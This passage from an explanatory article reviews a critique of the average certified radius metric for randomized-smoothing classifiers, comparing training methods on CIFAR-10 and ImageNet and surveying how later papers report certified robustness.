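Discarding and reweighting together produce more than half of the total gain in ACR. They lower clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raise certified accuracy at every nonzero radius. The result is similar at σ = 0.25, where clean accuracy falls from 81.3% to 81.1%. At σ = 1.00, where discarding removes 42% of the training images, clean accuracy falls by 2.7 points, but certified accuracy is higher from radius 0.25 onward.

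These results complicate the critique. Ignoring hard training images only slightly reduced test accuracy, perhaps because the network would not have learned to recognize most of them under noise anyway. At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy appears when adversarial noise is added, and training on that noise is a form of adversarial training. Salman and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that adversarial training trades accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones.

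### The ranking by ACR and by radius

The full comparison gives these ACRs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 | 0.733 | 0.875 |
| MACER | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.760 | – | – |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.790 | 0.824 | 1.040 |
| Consistency | 0.547 | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.822 | 0.982 |
| SmoothMix | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 1.047 |
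| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | – | 1.071 |
| Gaussian with the three changes | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 | 0.842 | 1.042 |

On CIFAR-10, the modified Gaussian training has the highest ACR at every noise level, but its lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.00. At σ = 0.25, its mean ACR over three random seeds was 0.561, below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, because the SmoothAdv network listed at σ = 0.50 is not the best one available. Jeong and Shin measured an ACR of 0.717 for another released network, which would put SmoothAdv level with consistency regularization.

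On ImageNet, the modified training achieves 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues left out reweighting there to save time. They discarded only images with p_A below 0.2 or 0.1, as judged by a separate network they had trained with Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, they used one noisy copy per image, so the attack searched for a harmful change to a single noisy image, much as SmoothAdv does on ImageNet. The match with SmoothAdv's ACR is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence about whether neglecting hard images was the cause.

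Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. Applying this to their own CIFAR-10 results gives, in percent:

| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
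| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Gaussian with the three changes | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

The method designed to exploit the ACR leads at every radius except 0, and CAT-RS is second from radius 0.5 onward. The recommended measure therefore produces nearly the same ranking as the ACR. Gaussian training is the best choice only for those who want high clean accuracy and don't need a certificate.

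The improvements at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. A user who needs protection at radius 1.0 gets it for 39% of images instead of 24%. But users who need one classifier for both large radii and clean images lose clean accuracy. At σ = 1.00, the three changes raise certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 6.0% to 20.6% and lower clean accuracy from 51.5% to 42.0%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application, but the ACR weighs the gain against the loss in the same way for every application.

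Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces. The objection is fair, but certified accuracy over the whole test set could hide the same failure. Finding it requires separate results for each person or class, such as the per-class results Mohapatra and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10.

### Why the same baseline has different scores

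Published ACRs for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 range from 0.491 to more than 0.56. This range is wider than the gap between consistency regularization and CAT-RS, so it matters which baseline a new method is compared with.

Zhai and colleagues reported an average certified radius of 0.491, and Jeong and Shin reported 0.525. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of test images, since the MACER code certified only 500 by default. Sun and colleagues obtained 0.562 by training on four noisy copies of each image instead of one, to match the newer methods. Their baseline also has higher clean accuracy, at 68.7% against 65.7%.

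The newer losses appear to reduce clean accuracy more when compared with the stronger baseline. Consistency regularization has about 64% clean accuracy at this noise level, one or two points below the older baseline but almost five below the stronger one. However, it used only two noisy copies, so the comparison with the stronger baseline slightly favors Gaussian training.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable because the networks differ too, as Sun and colleagues showed in their survey of 13 papers. A higher ACR in one paper may therefore reflect a better network, a larger number of noisy copies or different test images rather than a better loss.

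### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When certification budgets differ, Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from a large number of noisy copies of each image, such as 100,000. One classifier then counts as better than another only if, at every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images has p_A above that threshold.

The distribution makes it possible to predict certified accuracy for any budget without running the network again. Their example is the modified Gaussian network for σ = 1.00, certified at radius 0.5 with only 100 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.01:

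1. Find the lower bound that the radius requires, which is Φ(0.5), or 0.69.
2. Find the smallest p_A that should produce this bound with 100 copies. It is 0.81.
3. Look up the share of test images with a p_A of at least 0.81. It is 31.6%.

With 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the same network certifies 36.5% at this radius. The prediction is approximate because the number of correct votes varies between runs, so an image with a p_A of exactly 0.81 would pass about half the time.

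At a fixed σ and with many noise samples per image, certified accuracy at radius r is nearly the share of images with p_A above Φ(r/σ). The distribution of p_A therefore contains almost the same information as the published curve, plotted on a different horizontal axis, and readers can recover either one from the other.

It therefore does not solve the problem that led Zhai and colleagues to adopt the ACR. Two distributions can cross, just as two certified accuracy curves can, and then neither classifier counts as better. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training is always ahead at low thresholds and behind at high ones. Sun and colleagues found clear orderings for only a few pairs, such as CAT-RS over SmoothMix at σ = 0.50 and 1.00. Distributions at different noise levels also can't be compared directly, because the same p_A gives four times the radius at σ = 1.00 as at σ = 0.25.

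Converting between budgets is still useful because the standard budget requires a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), which trains a network to predict certified radii, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses the distribution of p_A to study smaller budgets. The loss of certified accuracy at any one radius depends on the model and dataset, so the paper derives an average loss over all thresholds of p_A between 0.5 and 1.

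### What papers have reported since

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a rebuttal of the critique, and no single measure has replaced the ACR. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and it names the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes as an open problem.

Researchers still use ACR. In September 2025, after the critique's publication, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art certified accuracy and ACR. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) applies smoothing to vectors that represent facts and divides the ACR by σ, because the appropriate noise level depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing by σ removes the reward for simply adding noise, but the score still depends on the certification budget.

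*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses one noise level for each method by maximizing the area under its certified accuracy curve, the same kind of quantity as the average certified radius. However, the paper uses "ACR" to mean certified accuracy at a given radius. It also reports the accuracy and average error of certified predictions alone, so a reader can tell how many predictions have a certificate and how good those predictions are.

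Other papers report results at specific radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only at radius 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies. A single radius suits a known attacker, but it doesn't measure protection beyond that radius.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at radii 0.05 and 0.15 and the median certified radius. For one dataset and model, the medians are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. All three equal 1.826σ, the largest radius that the paper's 200 noisy copies can certify at the usual error probability. Any classifier that votes unanimously on more than half of its inputs would have the same medians, so they reflect the noise level and the number of copies rather than the quality of the classifier.

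Three of the critique's four authors followed its advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (ICLR 2026), whose main results give certified accuracy at each radius and omit ACR. For inputs that need heavy noise, the method's strongest version uses the network they had trained to exploit ACR.
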